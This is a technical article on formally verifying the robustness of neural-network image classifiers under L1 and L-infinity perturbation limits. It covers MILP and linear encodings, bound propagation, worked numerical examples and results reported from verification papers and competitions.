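Gurobi's worked example for its commercial solver, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses deviation variables on a real MNIST network. The source image is a 4, the network has two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and the budget is δ = 5. The code declares 784 pixel variables and 784 deviation variables, all between 0 and 1, and adds the three lines of constraints above. The solver then maximises the score of the runner-up digit minus the score of 4, which is the negative of the margin.

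The count matches the solver's log. The problem starts with 1,679 rows, of which 1,569 express the L1 limit and 110 belong to the network. The 1,778 columns are the pixels, the deviation variables, the ten scores and 200 unknowns inside the network. A simplification step before the search removes 1,242 rows and 730 columns. Black background pixels probably account for much of this reduction, because for them the inequality dᵢ ≥ −xᵢ always holds and xᵢ can replace dᵢ.

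Simplification also leaves 78 unknowns that must be 0 or 1. They come from the ReLUs, because the L1 limit itself needs none.

Gurobi stops as soon as it finds an image on which the runner-up wins, or proves that there is none. The first image it found was not a counterexample, because 4 was still ahead by 8.98. The second put the runner-up ahead by 9.40, and the search ended after 1.92 seconds. The network classifies this second image as a 9.

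This is enough to show that the network is not robust around this 4 at δ = 5. It gives little information about how badly the network can fail, because the solver had by then only bounded the largest possible lead between 9.40 and 488.30. It also doesn't show that a counterexample needs the whole budget of 5. If the solver had instead proved that the runner-up never wins, eight more digits would still have needed checking.

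The upper bound of 1 on the deviation variables is harmless here, because no pixel in the range 0 to 1 can change by more than 1. If the code were reused for pixels from 0 to 255, keeping that bound would unintentionally add a second limit of one grey level on each pixel's change.

### Why "at least δ" is different

Suppose a verifier has proved that a digit is robust for δ = 5, and the next search should cover only images with a total change between 5 and 6. This search needs a lower limit, Σ|xᵢ − sᵢ| ≥ 5. Adding Σdᵢ ≥ 5 to the deviation inequalities does not enforce that limit, because each dᵢ can be larger than the true change. Even the unchanged source image satisfies the constraints when its deviation variables add up to 5. Overstating a change was harmless under an upper limit because it only made the limit harder to meet, but under a lower limit it admits images that have changed too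 little. The rise-and-fall encoding fails in the same way, because pᵢ and qᵢ can be large and equal when the pixel has not changed.

No other choice of linear constraints would help, even with extra variables. Take a grey pixel with value 0.5 and require a change of at least 0.2. The values 0.3 and 0.7 are both permitted, but their midpoint, 0.5, is not, so the permitted set is not convex. Linear constraints describe only convex sets, and projecting out extra variables keeps them convex.

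Unknowns restricted to 0 or 1 can. MOSEK, which makes another commercial solver, answers a user's question about fixing a sum of absolute values at an exact number by adding one such unknown, here called aᵢ, to each split. For pixels, the constraints are

pᵢ ≤ (1 − sᵢ)aᵢ and qᵢ ≤ sᵢ(1 − aᵢ).

If aᵢ = 1, the fall must be zero, and if aᵢ = 0, the rise must be zero. So pᵢ + qᵢ is now exactly the size of the change, and upper and lower limits on the sum are both correct. The general version uses a large constant M in place of 1 − sᵢ and sᵢ, which come from the pixel range. The lp_solve documentation warns against making M huge because solvers tolerate tiny errors in whole-number unknowns, and an error of 10⁻²⁰ multiplied by an M of 10³⁰ becomes 10¹⁰. This problem hardly arises with pixels, because neither 1 − sᵢ nor sᵢ exceeds 1.

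Black and white pixels don't need the extra unknown, because their absolute change is already linear within the pixel range. Only grey pixels add 0/1 decisions.

### Is the L1 limit linear?

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) disagrees with the encodings above. It describes Neurify, a verifier that encloses a network's scores between linear bounds and refines them with a solver. Wang, Pei and colleagues write that L1 and L2 limits need the extra constraints Σ|xᵢ| ≤ ε and Σxᵢ² ≤ ε, where xᵢ must stand for the change in pixel i. They call these constraints "no longer linear" and say they handle them with solvers that support quadratic constraints.

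This is correct for L2, but for L1 it is true only of the formula as printed, which contains absolute values. The L1 region is a polytope, and linear constraints describe it exactly once deviation variables replace the absolute values. A quadratic solver would not help with the printed formula, because an absolute value is not a quadratic expression, and after the replacement everything is linear.

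It isn't clear that Neurify used a quadratic solver for L1. Wang and colleagues report using lp_solve for linear constraints and Gurobi for L2 properties, and they explain in an appendix that lp_solve does not support quadratic objectives. They don't assign L1 to Gurobi in either passage, so the L1 queries may well have run as linear constraints. Their L1 experiments use one network, a self-driving car model with 30,000 inputs. Deviation variables would add 30,000 unknowns and 60,001 inequalities, so a linear encoding can still be large. The more important difference for a tool like Neurify, which starts from one interval per pixel, is that intervals can fully describe an L-infinity region but not an L1 region.

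The other statement contains a real mistake. Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, translate verification questions into quadratic programs, in which unknowns may be multiplied together. An appendix covers the L1 limit. Write tᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ for the changes. The appendix treats Σ|tᵢ| ≤ δ as equivalent to

t₁y₁ + t₂y₂ + … + tₙyₙ ≤ δ, with every yᵢ between −1 and 1,

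and concludes that one new vector y is enough to encode the limit.

The formula comes from Hölder's inequality, by which the sum on the left never exceeds Σ|tᵢ|. The sum reaches Σ|tᵢ| when each yᵢ is 1 for a brighter pixel and −1 for a darker one. The L1 limit therefore holds exactly when the inequality is true for every allowed y. The appendix omits "for every". Without it, a solver that treats y as an unknown needs to find only one value that works. y = 0 always works because it makes the left side 0 for any image, so even a photographic negative of the digit would pass with δ = 5.

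This encoding describes the whole pixel range. Proofs over that range would still be valid for the ball, but a verifier could prove almost nothing, and many of its counterexamples would far exceed the limit on the sum of changes. Restoring "for every" gives the sign patterns again, because the left side is largest when each yᵢ is 1 or −1.

The total change is the smallest value that Σdᵢ can take and the largest value that the sum with y can take. A single choice of d with Σdᵢ ≤ δ therefore proves that the total change is at most δ, which is why deviation variables can encode the limit. A single choice of y can't prove this, because it gives only a lower bound on the total change. The formula with y is instead an exact encoding of "at least δ", though it requires multiplying unknowns.

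The mistake does not affect any result in the paper, because Wang, Jha and Dvijotham ran experiments only with L2 limits. The correct form appears on the same page, in their general encoding for other norms. That encoding introduces non-negative unknowns yᵢ, which are deviation variables, and limits their sum. For L1 it reduces to |tᵢ| ≤ yᵢ and Σyᵢ ≤ δ.

### How the two regions compare

A limit of δ = 5 on the sum of changes allows five background pixels to turn completely white. A per-pixel limit of ε = 0.1 doesn't allow even one such change, but it does allow total changes of up to 78.4. Neither region contains the other, as a few candidates for the digit 1 show.

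| Candidate | Largest change | Total change | Within ε = 0.1 | Within δ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five pixels from black to white | 1 | 5 | no | yes |
| Six pixels from black to white | 1 | 6 | no | no |
| Fifty pixels by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | yes | yes |
| All 784 pixels by 0.006 | 0.006 | 4.7 | yes | yes |
| All 784 pixels by 0.1 | 0.1 | 78.4 | yes | no |

For any candidate, the largest change is at most the total, and the total is at most 784 times the largest change. This gives two chains of containments:

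- The L1 ball of radius 0.1 lies inside the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, which lies inside the L1 ball of radius 78.4.
- The L-infinity ball of radius 5/784, about 0.0064, lies inside the L1 ball of radius 5, which lies inside the L-infinity ball of radius 5.

The last of these balls contains every image, because no pixel can change by more than 1. The chains show that a robustness proof under one norm guarantees little under the other. A proof for ε = 0.1 guarantees robustness only up to δ = 0.1, which is the total change when one pixel changes by a tenth of its range. A proof for δ = 5 guarantees robustness only up to about ε = 0.0064.

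The two limits can also be compared by volume. If we ignore the pixel range, the L-infinity ball has volume (2ε)ⁿ and the L1 ball has volume (2δ)ⁿ/n!. With n = 784, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5, the L1 ball is smaller by a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁸. The volumes would be equal at δ ≈ 29. The smaller volume doesn't make δ = 5 the weaker requirement. A classifier with the margin 0.5 − x₁, where x₁ is a background pixel, is robust at ε = 0.1 but fails at δ = 5.

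### Imposing both limits

A modeller who wants to exclude both complete pixel flips and large totals can impose the two limits together. The permitted region is then the overlap of the box and the L1 ball, and linear constraints describe an overlap by simply joining the two lists. With deviation variables it is enough to add an upper bound to each one:

|xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ dᵢ ≤ ε for every i, and Σdᵢ ≤ δ.

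The first part, written as linear inequalities, forces each change to be at most ε. These inequalities exclude no permitted image, because dᵢ can be set to the true change. The bound of 1 in Gurobi's code is the same constraint with ε = 1.

One of the limits can be redundant. If ε is at least δ, the limit on the sum already keeps every pixel's change within ε. If δ is at least nε, where n is the number of pixels, the per-pixel limit already keeps the sum within δ. For the digit 1 with ε = 0.1 and δ = 5, neither limit is redundant, and at least fifty pixels have to change for the sum to reach 5.

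For the three-pixel classifier with a per-pixel limit of ε = 0.2 and a total budget of δ = 0.5, the worst candidate darkens the first pixel by 0.2, brightens the third by 0.2 and brightens the second by the remaining 0.1. The resulting image is (0.7, 0.6, 0.2), with margin 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5. The lowest margin was 0.4 with the per-pixel limit alone and 0.1 with the budget alone. Raising the budget to 0.6 makes it redundant, since three pixels can change by at most 0.2 each, and the lowest margin returns to 0.4. A budget of 0.6 alone would allow the counterexample (0.3, 0.5, 0), but the per-pixel limit excludes it because its first pixel has changed by 0.6.

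## Finding the nearest misclassified image

Proving that a network is robust around an image of the digit 1 at a fixed limit of ε = 0.1 doesn't establish whether it is robust at 0.15. A solver can instead treat ε as an unknown and look for the smallest value at which a misclassified image exists. The network is robust around the original image at every limit below that value and at no limit equal to or above it.

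### The distance as the objective

For L-infinity, one added unknown is enough. The solver minimises ε subject to the pixel range, the network's constraints, a margin of zero or less, and

−ε ≤ xᵢ − sᵢ ≤ ε for every i.

For L-infinity, the solver minimises ε under the same inequalities as the fixed box, which stay linear because ε is never multiplied by another unknown. For L1, it minimises d₁ + … + dₙ, where each deviation variable dᵢ is at least as large as the change in its pixel. Tjeng and colleagues use both objectives. They also give the L2 version, whose quadratic objective needs a different kind of solver.

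At the minimum, each deviation variable dᵢ equals the true change, because lowering any oversized dᵢ would lower the sum. The variables can be too large if the solver runs out of time and returns the best image found so far.

The three-pixel classifier starts with a margin of 1.6 and has weights of size 3, 1 and 2. Changing every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 6ε, so the smallest ε that brings the margin to zero is 1.6/6, or about 0.267. If we instead minimise δ, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, each unit of change lowers the margin by at most 3, so the smallest δ is 1.6/3, or about 0.533. A third search minimises the same sum with each pixel's change limited to 0.3.

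| Objective | Smallest value | Nearest image | Pixels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε | 0.267 | (0.633, 0.767, 0.267) | 3 |
| Sum of changes | 0.533 | (0.367, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Sum of changes, at most 0.3 per pixel | 0.7 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) | 3 |

The source image is (0.9, 0.5, 0). The changes in the first solution add up to 0.8, and the second solution changes one pixel by twice the largest change in the first.

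### Why the smallest sum changes few pixels

A unit of change adds the same amount to the sum in every pixel. To keep the sum as small as possible, we therefore change the pixel with the largest weight first and move to the next one only when the first reaches black, white or a cap. With the cap of 0.3, the first pixel lowers the margin by 0.9 and the third by 0.6. The remaining 0.1 has to come from the second pixel, which has the smallest weight.

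The L-infinity objective measures only the largest change to any pixel. Once one pixel has moved by ε, all the others can move by up to ε without increasing the objective, so the solution uses every pixel that helps cause the misclassification. A pixel with weight zero can also move, and restoring its original value wouldn't lower the objective. A nearest image under L-infinity may therefore contain changes that have nothing to do with the misclassification.

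The argument also applies to a ReLU network. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the problem becomes an LP, and many LP solvers return a corner of the permitted set. At a corner in the rise-and-fall form, each pixel that has changed only part of the way to black or white needs another constraint that holds with equality, either the sign condition of a ReLU or a condition on the scores. All the other pixels are unchanged, fully black or fully white. Counting constraints doesn't limit how many pixels change all the way to black or white, but each such change adds a lot to the sum, so the changes with the smallest sum tend to appear as a few conspicuous dots.

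Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, minimised the sum of the pixel changes dᵢ for MNIST digits on a network with three hidden layers of eight ReLUs each. They chose the wrong label by adding 5 to the digit modulo 10, so a 0 had to be classified as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. When they also required dᵢ ≤ 0.2 for every pixel, the changes spread over many more pixels, as they did for the toy classifier. They left out this optional cap when they measured solving times.

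These solutions can be farther from the original image than the nearest misclassified image is. Fischetti and Jo allowed only one target digit per image and required its score to be at least 20% higher than every other score, which is stricter than a change of label. The 20% condition also doesn't guarantee the target label. Their model applies a ReLU to the ten scores as well, so an image on which all ten are 0 would satisfy the condition without getting that label.

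### A search inside one linear region

The cheapest way to deal with the ReLUs is to search only where none of them switches. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, run the source image through the network, record which ReLUs are on, and require every candidate to keep that pattern. Within this region the scores are weighted sums of the pixels, so one LP finds the smallest ε. (Their printed formula for this step swaps the two outputs, so that ReLUs that are on return 0. The general ReLU formula in the same paper is correct.)

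Any image that this LP returns is a real counterexample, but a nearer one may lie just outside the region. Take a single pixel with source value 0.5 and the margin

x − 0.1 − 6·max(0, x − 0.6).

The ReLU is off at the source, so the LP covers only x ≤ 0.6. In that region, the margin reaches zero at x = 0.1, which is 0.4 from the source. Beyond 0.6, the margin falls steeply and reaches zero at x = 0.7, only 0.2 from the source.

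To save time, Bastani and colleagues also check only the class with the second-highest score, although a smaller change to the image may be enough to produce a different class. For example, if the second-highest class has a margin of 1 and the absolute values of its weights add up to 2, it overtakes the top class at ε = 0.5. A class with a margin of 2 and absolute weights adding up to 8 does so at ε = 0.25. Both shortcuts can make the computed distance too large, but never too small.

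Even so, the LP did better than the attack it was compared with. An attack is a fast search, usually guided by the network's gradients, that can find counterexamples but can't prove that there are none. On LeNet, a convolutional MNIST network with 99.08% accuracy, the LP found counterexamples within 20 of 255 grey levels (ε of about 0.078) for 7.15% of test images, while the attack found them for 1.32%. One published pair, a 1 and a 3, differs by at most 17 grey levels in any pixel. The LP took about 1.5 seconds per image when the solver added inequalities only after a solution violated them, and more than two minutes when it included them all from the start.

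Bastani and colleagues then trained LeNet further on the counterexamples. After two rounds on the attack's images, the share of test images for which the attack found counterexamples fell to 0.99%, but the LP still found them for 6.97%. After two rounds on the LP's images, the LP's share fell to 5.03%. Most of the apparent gain from training on the attack's images was specific to that attack. Results were much worse on a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the LP found counterexamples within 20 grey levels for 61.5% of test images, at an average distance of 2.82 levels.

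### Limits that decide ReLUs in advance

An exact search has to cover every on/off pattern, which is the job of the 0/1 unknown a in the MILP encoding. Two of the constraints on a ReLU's output h contain the known limits l < 0 < u on its input z:

h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, so loose limits cannot produce a wrong answer, but they can make the search far slower. If the limits are tight enough to show that a ReLU's input never changes sign, the encoding does not need the unknown a for that ReLU.

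Tight limits also help with the ReLUs that remain undecided. A MILP solver begins by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, and under that relaxation these two inequalities reduce to

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This straight line lies above the ReLU and touches it only at z = l and z = u. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the line allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). The solver has to split cases to remove this error.

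The second ReLU of the two-pixel network shows how the region sets the limits. Its input is x₁ − x₂, which is −0.1 at the source image (0.15, 0.25).

| Region | l | u | Largest h allowed at z = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε = 0.05 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 (always off) |
| ε = 0.15 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Whole pixel range | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the verifier minimises ε, it must compute l and u before it knows the size of the box. Limits for the whole pixel range are always valid but loose. If an attack finds a counterexample at a distance of 0.15, the nearest one is no further away, so the verifier can use the tighter limits for the box with ε = 0.15.

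Fischetti and Jo calculated limits over the whole pixel range, so the limits can be saved and reused for any image. They worked layer by layer, and for each ReLU they solved two smaller problems containing only the earlier layers to find the smallest and largest values its input could take. They then ran 100 searches per network, each with a 300-second time limit, once with the solver's own limits and once with the tightened ones.

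| Hidden ReLUs | Solved, solver's limits | Mean time | Solved, tightened limits | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 in 3 layers | 100% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 48 in 6 layers | 97% | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 46 in 4 layers | 64% | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 54 in 5 layers | 24% | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 70 in 5 layers | 7% | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

Unfinished runs count as 300 seconds, so the longer averages are too low. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden ReLUs took an hour or more.

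Tjeng and colleagues compute l and u for the box around each image. Their main test of this used a fixed limit on the image change rather than a search for the smallest change that causes misclassification. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1, their verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image. When l and u were computed for the whole pixel range instead, it took 57.96 seconds per image, plus a one-time 3,593 seconds to compute them.

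Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, greatly increased the average time, to 4,598 seconds. Several earlier MILP verifiers had used this symmetric form. It may be slower because the straight line then allows larger outputs. At z = 0, the line allows an output of about 0.1 when l = −0.1 and u = 10, but 5 when the limits are −10 and 10.

The size of a network turned out to be a poor guide to how long it takes to verify. These are averages per image at ε = 0.1, for MNIST networks trained to be robust:

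| Total ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Rivals ruled out in advance | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| 4,804, trained differently | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. More than half of its ReLUs were undecided, and the verifier could not rule out any rival digit before the search. For the first network, the number of undecided ReLUs rises sharply once ε passes 0.102, just above the limit it was trained for. Finding the nearest counterexample for such a network can therefore be much harder than checking it at its training limit.

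### Absolute value through a ReLU

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, wanted L1 distances from Reluplex. The published version of that solver accepted linear constraints and ReLUs, but had no absolute value. They therefore wrote

|z| = ReLU(2z) − z.

For a positive z this gives 2z − z = z, and for a negative z it gives 0 − z = −z. The identity is exact and needed no change to Reluplex, but it adds one ReLU per pixel. For an MNIST digit, that adds 784 ReLUs to a network with fewer than 100 hidden ReLUs, and Reluplex may have to split into cases on each added one.

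Deviation variables add no case splits, and their inequalities are half of the ReLU encoding. Let h = ReLU(2z) and d = h − z. The encoding's two lower bounds on h, h ≥ 2z and h ≥ 0, then become the deviation inequalities d ≥ z and d ≥ −z. The rest of the encoding only stops d from exceeding |z|, which is unnecessary when the sum of changes is minimised or has an upper limit. When the sum has a lower limit, the ReLU encoding is correct but deviation variables alone are not, because they can exceed the actual changes.

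The solver may need far fewer than 784 splits, because only grey pixels can change in both directions. It can fix the added ReLU for each black or white pixel in advance.

Carlini and colleagues found each minimum distance by bisection. They started from a counterexample that an attack had found, used Reluplex to check whether one existed within half that distance, and kept halving the interval until it was narrower than 0.001. They did this for all nine wrong labels on each of ten MNIST images, which made 90 searches per norm and network. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses images that an attack has altered.

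| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Proved minimum, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The means cover only the searches that finished, so the rows don't describe the same images.

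Few L1 searches finished, partly because of the added ReLUs and partly because L1 distances are larger and take more halvings to narrow to 0.001. Over all 90 searches on the ordinary network, the attack's images were at an average distance of 0.063 under L-infinity, which takes about 6 halvings, and 7.551 under L1, which takes about 13.

Nobody reran these searches with deviation variables, so it is unclear how much time the variables would have saved. Tjeng and colleagues used them and completed all their minimum-distance searches on small MNIST networks with 20 ReLUs per hidden layer. But their solver and networks were different, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the encoding alone.

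### How far off the estimates were

An attack's counterexample gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified image. A verifier that is sound but not complete can give a lower bound. Computing the exact distance shows how far off each bound is.

Tjeng and colleagues compared exact distances with those from four incomplete methods, averaged over 100 MNIST images. Under L-infinity, the best lower bound was less than half the true distance, so a network robust up to ε = 0.1 would be certified only up to about 0.05. They also report finding exact distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though they took Reluplex's times from another publication.

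In the L-infinity searches that finished, Carlini and colleagues found that the nearest counterexample was on average about 12% closer to the original image than the one the attack had found, for both networks. For many images the gap was 30% or 40%. The attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum. When they moved the starting image slightly towards the nearest counterexample, the same attack found it, but moving the starting image by small random steps made little difference.

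Exact distances also made it possible to test a defence, adversarial training, without relying on any attack. Across the 35 L-infinity searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of these searches, however, the distance shrank, by 12.8% on average. The test used only ten source images and one small architecture, so the factor of 4.2 is weak evidence about larger networks.

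Tjeng and colleagues took four networks with the same convolutional architecture, each trained for a different limit ε, and determined the exact share of MNIST test images on which each network can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack, missed more of these images when ε was larger.

| ε | Failures found by PGD | Exact share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
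| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD was most likely to fail to find a counterexample when the nearest one lay just inside the limit ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that this could be exploited, because a network whose nearest counterexamples all lie slightly inside ε would look robust under PGD even though it isn't.

### What complete verifiers reach now

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues wrote that sound verification worked only for networks with a few hundred nodes. Within about a year, Tjeng and colleagues checked a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at ε = 8/255, and their verifier reached the time limit on 0.31% of test images.

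The annual competition is now the broadest test of verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The largest network is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It still uses the MILP encoding for smaller networks, after first computing tight bounds on the ReLUs. For larger networks, it splits the cases itself and computes bounds for many of them at once on a graphics processor.

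That total makes the problem look easier than it is, because SuperSimple, an entry that runs an attack and then computes bounds without case splitting, settled 1,551 of the same instances. Almost half of the instances therefore didn't need a complete search.

Another experiment in the same report, on six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, had less encouraging results, even though all six were trained to make their robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. The time-out rate was highest, at 14.33%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 had a rate of only 1.32%, but it classified 57.74% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 85.37% for the first.

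These results are all for fixed limits. Finding the smallest distance by bisection takes several fixed-limit queries per image, with radii that converge on the smallest one at which a misclassified image exists. Just below that radius, the lowest margin is barely above zero, so even slightly loose bounds can prevent a proof.

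## Computing bounds over each region

Many large-scale verifiers use bound propagation instead of passing the limits on an image to an LP solver. They find a linear function a·x + c, with one weight aᵢ per pixel and a constant c, that is at or below the margin everywhere in the region. A formula then gives the function's lowest value over the region. If this value is positive, the margin is positive for every image in the region and the rival class cannot win. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true margin may be well above the linear function. Bound propagation is sound, but it is complete only if the verifier also splits undecided ReLUs into cases.

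### From the output back to the input

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, two layers of two ReLUs and one output f. The output stands for the margin:

- z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂
- z₃ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ and z₄ = 2h₁ + h₂
- f = −2h₃ + h₄

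Each hᵢ is max(0, zᵢ). The source input is (0, 1), where f = 6, and the per-input limit is ε = 2. The inputs are not pixels, so x₁ can run from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3.

The verifier first passes intervals forward through the network. This puts z₁ between −5 and 7, z₂ between −10 and 18, z₃ between −36 and 28, z₄ between 0 and 32, and f between −56 and 32. The true range of f, which Marzari and colleagues computed with MILP, is −33.0 to 18.89. The lower bound of −56 is too low because it would need h₃ = 28 and h₄ = 0 at once, but h₃ = 28 requires h₁ = 7, which makes h₄ at least 14.

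A backward pass preserves some of these connections. It needs linear bounds on each ReLU. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A MILP solver gets the third inequality when it lets a ReLU's 0/1 variable take fractional values. The three inequalities enclose a triangle on a graph of h against z, so researchers call them the triangle relaxation. Some papers use the name Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's tool.

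To bound f from below, the verifier starts at the output and replaces each undecided ReLU with a line. A ReLU with a negative weight gets the upper line. A ReLU with a positive weight gets a lower line h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the steps are:

1. z₄ is never negative, so h₄ = z₄. The weight of h₃ is negative, and its upper line is 0.4375(z₃ + 36). This gives f ≥ −0.875z₃ + z₄ − 31.5.
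2. Writing z₃ and z₄ in terms of h₁ and h₂ gives f ≥ −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5.
3. The upper line for h₁ is 7(z₁ + 5)/12, and the lower line for h₂ is 0. This gives f ≥ −0.875z₁ − 35.875.
4. Writing z₁ in terms of the inputs gives f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

The last expression reaches its minimum over the box, −42, at (2, 3). This lower bound is better than −56 but still well below the true minimum of −33.

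The choice of α can greatly affect the bound. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan et al., 2026) uses a common rule that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, so the same weights serve for both the lower and upper bounds on f. In this network, the rule sets α to 18/28 for h₂, and the bound over the box falls to −56.2, slightly worse than the interval bound. The verifier α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to raise the final bound. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can only make the bound looser.

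### The last step

Let tᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ be the change in pixel i. The linear function a·x + c equals its value at the source image plus Σaᵢtᵢ, so the verifier only has to find the minimum of this sum.

Under an L-infinity limit, each |tᵢ| is at most ε, so aᵢtᵢ is at least −ε|aᵢ|. It reaches this minimum when pixel i changes by ε in the direction that lowers the function. Because the pixels can change independently, all the terms can reach their minimums at once, and the largest possible decrease in the function is exactly ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

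Under an L1 limit, let A be the largest |aᵢ|. Then

Σaᵢtᵢ ≥ −Σ|aᵢ||tᵢ| ≥ −A Σ|tᵢ| ≥ −Aδ.

A candidate that changes only the pixel with the largest |aᵢ|, by the full δ, reaches this value, so the loss is exactly δ times the largest |aᵢ|.

Both results are cases of Hölder's inequality, by which |Σaᵢtᵢ| is at most the Lp norm of t times the Lq norm of a, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ counts as 0. Two such norms are called dual to each other, so L1 and L-infinity are dual, and L2 is its own dual.

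| Region | Loss | A worst candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity, limit ε | ε times the sum of the \|aᵢ\| | every pixel changes by ε |
| L1, budget δ | δ times the largest \|aᵢ\| | one pixel changes by δ |
| L2, radius ρ | ρ times the square root of Σaᵢ² | each change is proportional to its weight |

The linear function for the small network equals −36.75 at the source. Over the box with ε = 2, it decreases by at most 2 × (1.75 + 0.875) = 5.25, so its minimum is again −42. Over the L1 ball with δ = 2, it decreases by at most 2 × 1.75 = 3.5, so its minimum is −40.25.

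The last step works for many other regions too. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, require only that the region be bounded and that a linear function be easy to optimise over it, which also covers limits on the number of changed pixels. (Their printed formula for norm balls leaves out the source image and the radius, and it has a minus sign although the problem is a maximum. It is correct as the minimum over a ball of radius 1 around zero.)

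### Adding the pixel range to the L1 ball

Hölder's formula for the L1 ball does not include the pixel range limits. In the three-pixel classifier, with source image (0.9, 0.5, 0), margin 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.6 and budget δ = 1, the formula gives a lowest margin of 1.6 − 3 = −1.4. The image with this margin has x₁ = −0.1, which is below the pixel range.

To account for the pixel range, let rᵢ be the distance pixel i can move in the harmful direction before it reaches black or white. If aᵢ is positive, darkening the pixel lowers the function, so rᵢ = sᵢ. If aᵢ is negative, rᵢ = 1 − sᵢ. The task is then to choose amounts dᵢ between 0 and rᵢ, with a sum of at most δ, that maximize Σ|aᵢ|dᵢ.

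As in the search for the smallest sum of changes, the margin falls furthest when the budget goes first to the pixel with the largest |aᵢ|, and to the next pixel only when the first reaches the end of its range. With δ = 1, the first pixel uses 0.9 of the budget and lowers the margin by 2.7. The remaining 0.1 goes to the third pixel and lowers the margin by 0.2. The minimum is therefore 1.6 − 2.9 = −1.3, at (0, 0.5, 0.1).

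There is also a way to check this answer without sorting. For any number λ ≥ 0, the loss is at most

λδ + Σrᵢ max(0, |aᵢ| − λ),

because each unit of budget costs at most λ plus the excess of its pixel's weight over λ, and that excess applies to at most rᵢ units. Setting λ to the largest |aᵢ| gives Hölder's formula. Setting λ = 0 gives the loss over the whole pixel range. The best λ is the weight of the pixel on which the budget runs out, here 2, and the formula gives 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, the same loss as before.

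The pixel range can matter even when δ is tiny. If the third pixel had a weight of 5 instead of −2, Hölder's formula would give a loss of 5δ, which would require darkening a pixel that is already black. The true loss would be 3δ for small δ. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the formula's result can easily depend on an impossible change.

The same procedure handles a per-pixel limit of ε if rᵢ is replaced with min(rᵢ, ε). If there is no limit on the sum, every pixel changes by the maximum allowed amount, and the loss over a clipped box is Σ|aᵢ| min(rᵢ, ε).

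### The cost of a box around the ball

A tool that accepts only one interval per pixel can check an L1 limit by enclosing the ball in the box with ε = δ. For the three-pixel classifier with δ = 0.6, the clipped box is

- 0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
- 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- 0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.6

The box's lowest margin is −1.9, at (0.3, 1, 0.6), compared with −0.2 for the ball, so the classifier isn't robust in either region. At δ = 0.5, the classifier is robust over the ball, but the box's lowest margin is −1.4. The candidate with that margin, (0.4, 1, 0.5), has a total change of 1.5, three times the budget.

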